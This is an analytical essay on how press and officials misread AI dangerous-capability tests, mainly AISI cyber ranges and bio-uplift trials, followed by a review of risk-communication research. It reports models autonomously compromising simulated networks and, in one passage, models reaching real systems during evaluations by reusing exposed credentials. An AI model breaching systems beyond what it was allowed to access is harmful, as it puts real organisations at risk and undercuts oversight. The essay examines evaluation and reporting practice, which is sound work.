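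Ranges quickly stop being useful as tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate in months. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. When this happens, evaluators move to a harder test and the success rate drops back towards zero for many models, as it did for Sol. A model can therefore score high on an old range and low on a new one without having become weaker. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so the April and December results don't form a single trend line.

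There is now some evidence from outside the ranges, and it is mixed. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that there had been no rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

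The NCSC's details don't support the most alarming reading of Zero Energy. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Freely available attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access, let them use familiar methods faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and for less money. They weren't doing original security research on hardened networks. A test of whether a model can take over one difficult network isn't designed to measure these changes.

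## How journalists and policymakers read the results

Most people who hear about these tests see only a headline or a sentence in somebody else's letter, and never open the system card or the institute's post. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how the press covers dangerous capability evaluations, so individual cases can show which mistakes readers make but not how common they are. Striking cases are also the easiest to find.

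### Two readings of three in ten

In April, AISI reported in one sentence that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack in The Last Ones and that it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Two articles drew opposite conclusions from this result about the model's ability to carry out long attacks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026) called it the first model to finish, "although only in a minority of attempts", and concluded that the model stood out in long attacks. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, an article for the technology outlet DIGIT, that it "only managed to get the job done" three times, and concluded that it struggled with long attacks.

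Quinn and UC Today both reported the numbers correctly but drew different comparisons. Quinn compared the model's 30% success rate on the network with its 73% on expert-level hacking puzzles, which made the model look weak at long attacks. UC Today compared the 30% with earlier models' results on the same network, where none had ever finished the attack. UC Today's comparison is sounder, because the puzzles and the network differ in difficulty, and any model will score lower on a harder test.

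UC Today misread the results on the short tasks. It judged Mythos Preview roughly level with its rivals because they all had similar scores on apprentice-level puzzles, where Mythos Preview solved more than 85%. When scores are that high, a better model has little room to score higher.

AISI had also written that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, since its ranges had no defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* opens by presenting this uncertainty as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on any. The article quotes AISI's own sentence further down, so someone who read that far could have noticed the difference.

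The failure on Cooling Tower caused similar trouble. Quinn called it a false negative, meaning that the test had missed an ability the model really had. Nobody knew in April whether the model had that ability, because it had never reached the industrial controls.

In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the model nowhere near as frightening as some commentators had claimed, but accepted that it was more useful to attackers than its predecessors. Much of his reassurance came from AISI's description of the targets as "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". He hoped that no critical infrastructure still fits that description.

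A month later the newer version of Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's ranges. The Decoder's headline called it the first model "to clear all cyberattack simulations" from the agency. There were only two simulations, and clearing one meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The article gives the counts, 6 of 10 and 3 of 10, but someone who read only the headline would probably imagine a model that no longer fails. The headline *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* includes the number of attempts in eleven words, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it.

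### Was the model overhyped?

By June, people were divided over whether Anthropic had exaggerated or the danger was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding flaws from its claim of a leap in exploiting them, which most coverage had treated as a single claim.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index is rough. Most of its benchmarks score single attempts, but a few count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts.

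Epoch AI was much less sure about a leap in finding flaws. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations ran 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. A better model and a bigger search would both raise the count, and nobody had published the number of flaws found per dollar, which would help separate the two effects.

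According to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. They remarked that there were few false positives, which is true in absolute terms, but four of the five reports were false.

Epoch AI also found that some of the disagreement had an innocent cause, because several early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the weaker of two versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from 7 April, and it later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. By this account, people who took comfort from the April result were looking at a weaker model than the one already in use.

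Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that the clear advance was only in exploits. That seems right, and it's more useful than either camp's answer.

### Zero Energy "in five hours"

In AISI's December result, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so journalists and policymakers had no failures to leave out. They could still leave out that safeguards were off, there were no defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the model a head start.

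Thesis9 put all three in its first paragraph, after answering its headline question with "Yes, in a test setting". *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave them their own section, with a heading that translates as "Real attacks are not so easy". It also noted that the network was smaller than most and that the models still had no login credentials. Constantin mentioned the safeguards directly below the headline and the configuration mistake in the text.

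Headlines had room for only one detail, and several editors chose the completion time. Five hours was the time of the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, and GPT-6 Astra's median run took eight times as long. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, correctly attributed the time to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) attributed it to both models.

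The fastest run still matters to an attacker who can pay for several at once. Someone who started twelve copies together would have controlled the network after about five hours. By then, the twelve copies would have cost perhaps $600 in total, assuming each spent money at the same rate as the fastest run, which cost $50.

Other editors left the time out of the headline. Geo News (2026) and CNA (2026) both used the headline *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. Geo News put the time in the line underneath, while CNA summarised the models' experimental way of working. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, focused on the test itself, which is probably the safest choice because the result certainly shows that AISI needs a harder range.

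The worst of these headlines was from the Polish site Benchmark.pl, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". AISI had tested a pre-release model without the safeguards that the public version of ChatGPT has, and the "British security" was an imaginary company's network. The article's summary does describe a test range, but people who saw only the headline would have thought that a public chatbot had broken into real British systems.

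In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Armadin's David Slater said, "We're testing maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities," and added that nobody was close to measuring danger in a real environment. He was speaking in July, before Zero Energy, which is a better test than the ones he had in mind.

### One laboratory trial, two headlines

Journalists could summarize Active Site's trial with 153 novices in opposite ways. Its main comparison found no significant difference between the groups, but they could instead report the much larger number from cell culture, the task with the strongest sign of a benefit.

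Quantum Zeitgeist ran the headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The 69% is accurate, but 55% of the people without models succeeded at the same task. At that rate, about 43 of the 53 successes in the model group would have happened anyway, yet the headline implies the models were responsible for all of them. It also uses the most favourable of the three core tasks, when only 5.2% of the model group completed all three.

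The article itself is far more careful. It gives both groups' rates for cell culture and for the whole sequence, and states that the overall difference was not significant. It does misreport one result. For the chance that models helped people get further through the steps of a task, it has 95% to 99%, where the paper has 81% to 96%. (An earlier draft of the paper may explain this.)

The opposite summary, that models didn't help novices, is more respectable but nearly as misleading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans know the trial well, yet the title of their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, assumes that models gave no uplift. The trial could not establish this, because its result is compatible with models more than doubling the completion rate. An accurate summary would be "The trial found no clear benefit."

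Which misreading does more harm probably depends on the audience. A biosecurity official who reads "didn't help" may worry less about models newer and better than the ones in the trial. Someone who reads "69%" may think two-thirds of beginners can make a virus, although the figure is for keeping human cells alive, a routine skill in thousands of ordinary laboratories.

### "At most a mild uplift"

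In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks involved in making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

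In its summary, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the gain was too small to be conclusive. Further down, it took the results to indicate that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats. Bloomberg reported in its headline that OpenAI had found little risk of GPT-4 helping people create bioweapons.

Later accounts treated a gain in marks on a written exercise as a level of risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm and what else stops them. They also treated an inconclusive result as reassuring. With 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a gain that mattered.

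OpenAI was partly responsible for this, because "at most" sounds like an upper bound, while the study's average gains were estimates and the true gains could have been larger. Marcus found the same figures worrying, partly because OpenAI had corrected for testing several outcomes at once, which makes any single gain harder to call significant. That correction is standard, but in a safety test a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm, so his complaint deserved more attention than it got.

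GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the study now matters mainly as an example of how "no significant uplift" turns into "little risk".

### What officials cited

Officials work from the same reports. Their documents show which results they cited, but seldom whether those results changed anyone's mind.

#### The letters of April

A few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's technology secretary and security minister told business leaders in a letter that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They gave no success rate and left out AISI's warnings about undefended networks.

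The ministers also wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The ministers may have had a newer figure. If they were rounding AISI's estimate, the rounding matters more than it seems to, because doubling every four months produces eightfold growth in a year, compared with less than sixfold at 4.7 months.

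Six days later a director of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same test. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, and two lines later as "a clear escalation". AISI's post used neither "substantially" nor "incrementally", and called the model "a step up". AISI had found continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the long attack, so "incrementally" fits the first result and "substantially" fits the second. A company that received both letters could not have told which to believe, because neither included a number from the test.

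The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* reported the limits of AISI's test alongside the ministers' warning. It quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, who compared the model to a striker scoring freely against teams with no goalkeeper. His comparison conveys the test's main limit, which two official letters had failed to do. Quinn's *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs* instead heightened the tone with “superhacker”, a word the ministers had not used.

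At most, the test result explains the timing and urgency of the ministers' letter. The letter repeated existing government advice, and the ministers acknowledged that the recommended steps were the same as for traditional threats. They also mentioned Anthropic's announcement of the week before and an OpenAI programme announced the previous night, and the governor of the Bank of England had raised the alarm too. Leaving out the denominator did little practical damage here, because a firm should install its security updates whether the model succeeds three times in ten or nine times in ten.

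#### A claim that lost its author

New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, relied on Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos Preview. The agency's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* attributes its claim about one ability to Anthropic ("Anthropic says"), but states without attribution that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. According to Quinn's first article, an analysis by Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic had extrapolated that figure from fewer than 200 manually checked reports. Extrapolating from a sample is legitimate, but readers need to know that it happened, and the agency's document neither mentions the sample nor names Anthropic as the source of the figure.

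#### The response to Zero Energy

On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. The title is more dramatic than the text, which describes "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes that milder phrase.

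Chen reports that Haigh thought it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, given the standard of security that the NCSC normally sees. Many readers overlook that last condition, but the conclusion depends on it. AISI had shown that the models could take over one fairly secure network that had no defenders. Whether they could do the same to real companies depends on how well those companies defend themselves, which the NCSC knows from its own work.

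Haigh gave AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind as four to six months, and used it to argue that similar abilities would probably be freely available during 2027. He advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and fix flaws within hours. He admitted that only the urgency of these measures was new.

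The NCSC cites Zero Energy, but it had reviewed the design of the range, so it was partly a source as well as a reader. It had also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks shortly before, and those attacks might have prompted much the same advice without the test.

陈 also mentions that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told Parliament that countries must quickly agree on "red lines" for AI. He spoke the day before AISI published, though the timing could make his remark look like a response to Zero Energy. He may have known the result, since the runs had finished in mid-November, but nothing on the public record shows that he did.

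#### A hearing without a rate

The best-known use of a dangerous capability test in a hearing included no success rate. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that models could already supply some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He added that extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. The senators could not have checked either statement, because Anthropic had not published how often the models got a step right, or compared that rate with what people could find unaided.

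Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models. It is tempting to join the two events. The order cites no test, however, and Anthropic was only one of many voices on the subject. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

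#### Decisions inside companies

The link between a result and an action is clearest in developers' own safety frameworks, because these set out in advance what a result should lead to. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's early test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them.

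The press tends to treat inconclusive results as reassuring. Under these frameworks, however, a finding that the developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can be enough to require protection, which is sensible when the possible harm is large. The weakness is that the developer also decides how thoroughly to test, and a company that runs a small test can easily find nothing.

According to Constantin, AISI later said that Zero Energy supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November, before AISI published. Outside agreement like this makes the decision more credible, but it isn't evidence of what led to the decision.

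### Whose mistake it was

Four errors account for nearly all of these cases. In the table, "source" means whoever ran the test or published the original claim.

| Error | Case | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost denominator | "Clear all" simulations | Reader: The Decoder's headline |
| Lost denominator | Zero Energy "in five hours" | Readers: several headline writers, who used one run of twelve |
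| Lost denominator | "Thousands" of vulnerabilities | Both: Anthropic extrapolated, and NCSC NZ dropped the attribution |
| Lost comparison group | 69% success in cell culture | Reader: Quantum Zeitgeist's headline |
| Null result read as safety | GPT-4 poses "little risk" | Both: OpenAI's "at most", then Bloomberg's headline |
| Null result read as safety | Mythos Preview "can't reliably" attack hardened networks | Reader: Help Net Security, about something AISI had not tested |
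| Test read as real world | "ChatGPT broke British security" | Reader: Benchmark.pl's headline |
| Test read as real world | Warning to businesses without the test's limits | Reader: the ministers, though AISI belongs to Kendall's department |

Journalists and policymakers introduced most of these errors themselves, often in the headline of an article that had the facts right. Anyone who reads the full article can easily correct those. Errors in the source itself are harder to catch, because every later account repeats them and a journalist would need the original data to notice.

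Some of the vivid wording in the coverage also came from AISI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the new tests and that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Constantin's headline includes the first phrase and Shanklin's subheading includes the second. Both phrases fairly describe what happened, but neither the post nor those headlines mentioned that the safeguards were off.

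### What research on press releases suggests

Health researchers have systematically studied how findings pass from scientific papers to press releases to the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed.

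A third of the press releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. 81% of news stories overclaimed in this way when the release did, compared with 18% when it didn't. The figures were 58% and 17% for exaggerated advice to readers, and 86% and 10% for animal studies presented as if they applied to people. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' releases. The exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage.

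These are correlations, and they may arise because some findings tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019), including Sumner, tested whether changing a press release changes the news coverage. They randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to stay unchanged, to have their main claims matched to the strength of the evidence, to carry an explicit caveat about causes, or to have both changes.

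These results need to be read as carefully as those of an uplift trial. Among releases assigned to have matched claims, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% for the rest. The difference was small, but press offices did not always follow their assignment, and many releases in the comparison group also became more cautious. When the researchers grouped releases by what they actually contained, 60% of headlines fitted the evidence if the release had matched claims, compared with 32% if it did not. News stories included an explicit caveat 20% of the time when the release had one and never when it did not. These groups were not randomly assigned, so comparing them probably overstates the effect.

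Either way, the cautious releases did not lose coverage. That removes the main argument for leaving the limits out, at least in health news.

AI evaluations differ from health research in ways that could limit the comparison. Health press releases mostly overstate causes, while the main problem in reports of capability tests is missing denominators and conditions. The institute's blog post serves as the press release, and reporters often link to it. A company that publishes a system card is also selling the model, and may gain from making it sound powerful or safe. Still, the trial's figure for caveats is consistent with the coverage of Zero Energy, where AISI stated near the top of its post that the safeguards were off and several reporters repeated this. But even when a health release included a caveat, only a fifth of the stories mentioned it, so a limit that readers must not miss probably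 has to be in the same sentence as the number.

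## What experiments on risk communication found

Readers can misunderstand a percentage even when a journalist has copied it correctly and included its conditions. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades, mostly with medical risks and weather forecasts. Their results are directly relevant to how to present a figure like "3 of 10", though some conflict.

### Thirty percent of what

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in the autumn of 2002. Respondents chose whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of respondents in each European city did. The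 Europeans mostly thought it would rain for 30% of the time, and they picked the correct answer as the least appropriate more often than either of the others.

Some people gave other interpretations when they explained the forecast in their own words. Several thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

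Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public. A percentage attached to a single event doesn't specify its reference class (the cases it is a percentage of), so people fill one in. The paper describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

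Readers could misunderstand a "30% success rate" on The Last Ones in the same way. It means that the model succeeded in three runs out of ten, but a reader could think that the model can break into three networks out of ten, or that it gets 30% of the way through an attack. The last misreading is especially bad because it implies that no attack succeeded.

In 1980, Murphy and colleagues found that most of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, misunderstood what a 30% forecast of rain refers to. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist, later found that people still confused the chance of rain with the area or time it would cover, as the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes. Experience seems to help only a little. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the correct meaning more often, but the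 correlation was 0.2.

The confusion may not do much harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to area, so people who interpreted the number differently would have behaved much the same. Misreading an attack success rate could matter more, because a company that thinks no attack succeeded has less reason to act than one that knows three did.

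Percentages can communicate risk clearly when they specify the group and the time period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, describes "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" as about as clear as "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". It criticizes "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for omitting both the group and the period.

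### Counts that make a calculation easier

Counts have a clearer advantage when a reader has to combine several rates. The standard test is a problem about a rare condition and an imperfect sign of it. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) uses a population in which 0.01% of people are addicted to heroin. Everyone who is addicted has fresh needle marks, and so do 0.19% of those who are not. The reader has to work out how likely it is that someone with fresh needle marks is addicted.

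Most people greatly overestimate the chance that someone with needle marks is addicted, often because they overlook how rare addiction is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The same facts are easier to handle as counts. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks. Another 190 have needle marks but aren't addicted. So 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

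Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the format of the numbers was a large part of what made Bayesian problems difficult, and later work supports them. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers and found that counts helped on average, which is among the best-replicated results in the field. Weber and colleagues report that in the published version of this analysis, 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts.

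Three-quarters of people still failed when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of them converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. They suspect schools are partly responsible, because German pupils spend years learning to calculate with probabilities and may come to think of counts as less rigorous.

*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 students, found that counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the right answer with counts, which is above the average in the meta-analysis but still fewer than half, even though the problems came from their own profession.

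Estimates of AI misuse often have this nested structure. In the earlier hypothetical case, 1,000 people attempt an attack and 200 of them use a model. Ten of the 200 succeed, and eight of those ten would have succeeded without it. A reader can see that the model accounts for two successes. The same facts are harder to combine as percentages (20% use the model, 5% of users succeed, and 4% of users would have succeeded anyway).

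The evidence doesn't show that "4 of 77" is easier to understand than "5.2%". In the broad sense, a natural frequency is any rate stated as a count out of a number of cases, but the experiments that made the term famous asked people to calculate something from sets of counts from one population. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, use the term only for such sets of counts, because mixing the two senses makes the findings look contradictory. The best reason to print "4 of 77" is that it shows how many people took part.

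### The patient who seemed more dangerous

Counts can also change how worried people feel. In a series of studies reported in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether a psychiatric patient would harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied.

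In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe an experiment in which clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient, "Mr. Jones". Some read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and others read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Of those who saw the count, 41% would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who saw the percentage. Clinicians also considered him more dangerous when they read "10 of 100" than when they read "10%".

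Slovic and colleagues suggest that responses differed because the two versions call up different images. The percentage made people think of one man who would probably harm nobody, whereas the count made them think of the violent patients among the hundred. One respondent given the count pictured "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

These were experienced professionals making a familiar kind of decision, so lack of expertise can't explain the result. But the result has only partly held up. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, found that counts led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. A vivid description of the violence had the same effect on the same group. Perhaps they had more images of violence to draw on.

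Ancker and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a much larger body of research. They reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles on how people respond to a single health probability, and judged the evidence strong that percentages and counts out of 100 or 1,000 cause about the same concern. (The example in their table pairs 1% with 10 in 100, which must be a slip.)

Both results may be right. The review covers patients and other laypeople thinking about health, while Slovic's clinicians were deciding whether to release someone who might attack a stranger. The original effect may also have been unusually large by chance. For AI tests, the safest conclusion is that a count out of 100 will usually alarm people no more than the equivalent percentage, but may alarm them more when they can easily picture the harm.

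The evidence on who is most affected is less clear. Zhu and Feldman repeated four well-known numeracy experiments online with 860 Americans. Less numerate people were more easily swayed by positive or negative wording and by misleading ratios, but more numerate people were swayed more in an experiment on bets. In the experiment that compared counts with percentages, numeracy made no clear difference when the researchers split people into high and low scorers. A link appeared only when they used the full range of scores. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, called the main result on this point inconclusive. The replication tested whether numeracy changes the effect of the format, so it can't show whether Slovic's effect is real.

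#### One in nineteen

The "1 in X" format raises concern fairly reliably. In this format, the model group's success rate in Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of 77, is about 1 in 19. Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings in which people saw a risk as larger, or worried about it more, when it was given as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a count out of a round number, and six findings that showed no such effect. They rate the evidence as strong.

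The effect also appears with desirable outcomes. Pighin (2023) describes an experiment in which more people wanted to buy a lottery ticket when the chance of winning was given as "1 in 27" than when it was given as "37 in 1000" or "3.7%". Pighin adds that nearly all the research concerns judgements and intentions in imaginary situations, and few studies have checked what people actually do.

This result shows that a popular theory, that people ignore the denominator, is too simple to predict how they will react. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10, although they knew that the second gave them a better chance. Slovic and colleagues conclude that people picture the winning beans and neglect the rest. If so, "10 in 100" should seem more likely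 than "1 in 10", but the "1 in X" experiments find the reverse. The results may differ because the jelly beans were visible objects in two bowls that people compared directly, whereas the later experiments mostly gave people one written risk.

Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number*, found that people thought COVID-19 a greater risk when they read the total number of cases than when they read a rate with a small denominator. Totals such as "thousands of vulnerabilities" may well have the same effect. One finding in the review by Ancker and colleagues suggests that people also worry more about a risk written with extra digits, such as 10.455%, than about one written as 11%. If that is right, the two decimals in Anthropic's uplift ratio of 2.53 make it slightly more alarming, but a single finding is weak evidence.

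Adding a comparison does not make a number neutral either. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which tested formats for risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, points out that small numbers mean little without context, but that it is "hard, if not impossible" to choose context that informs without persuading. Human baselines present the same difficulty. "Less than half the questions right" and "better than 94% of virologists" describe the same model on the same test, but they probably worry readers to different degrees.

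### Doubling a small risk

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot compared with older pills. By the usual account, the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either the older or the newer pills.

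The case is a warning about relative risk, but it wasn't an experiment, so nobody can know how many women would have stopped if the committee and the newspapers had led with "one more woman in 7,000".

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) combines 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. Most of the review concerns treatments that reduce a risk. If a drug lowers the share of people who break a hip from 10% to 5%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 20, because 20 people must take the drug to prevent one fracture.

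The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. A positive number means that the format named first scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | How large the effect seems | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
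| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

A difference of 0.66 is substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. The two groups understood their figures about equally well. Relative figures can therefore be more persuasive without confusing people, and a test of comprehension alone wouldn't detect this effect.

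The same probably holds when a risk goes up, as in an uplift trial, though the review's evidence is about reductions. If so, a headline reporting that models "more than quintupled" novices' scores on a virology test would persuade more people than one reporting a gain of 23 points, even though both would be accurate.

Participants understood the number needed to treat least well of the formats tested. Similar figures in capability testing include the average number of attempts per success and "one extra success for every seven beginners". These figures are useful to an analyst working out an attacker's costs, but this evidence makes it doubtful that they help a general reader, so they should at least appear beside the plain rates.

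Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality. Its search for studies ended in October 2007, and none of the studies measured what people later did or involved policymakers. Health professionals and consumers responded similarly, which is some reason to think policymakers would too.

### "Unlikely"

People differ widely in what they take probability words to mean, which is a problem for evaluators who use them instead of percentages. In the best-known tests, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "unlikely" as a probability of at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. People understood the terms as much less extreme than the IPCC intended, and took "very unlikely" to mean a probability well above 10%. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to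 the definitions.

Official scales also use different words for the same probability. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a table in which the Dutch meteorological institute described a 10 to 30% chance of rain as "almost none". On the IPCC's scale, most of that range would be "unlikely".

Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 30% of its runs. A successful run was therefore "unlikely" by the IPCC's definition and on the edge of "almost none" by the Dutch one. Used alone, either label would mislead readers of a cyber evaluation, because it describes a single attempt and an attacker may make many. Three attempts give a roughly 70% chance of at least one success.

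Phrases such as OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" are vaguer still, because no official scale defines them.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Organisations often leave out confidence intervals for fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified.

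In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal warning. The difference between the estimate alone and the range was not statistically significant.

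Pooling the four online experiments gives a more precise answer, again in standard deviations from the group that saw no uncertainty:

| What people rated | With a numerical range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

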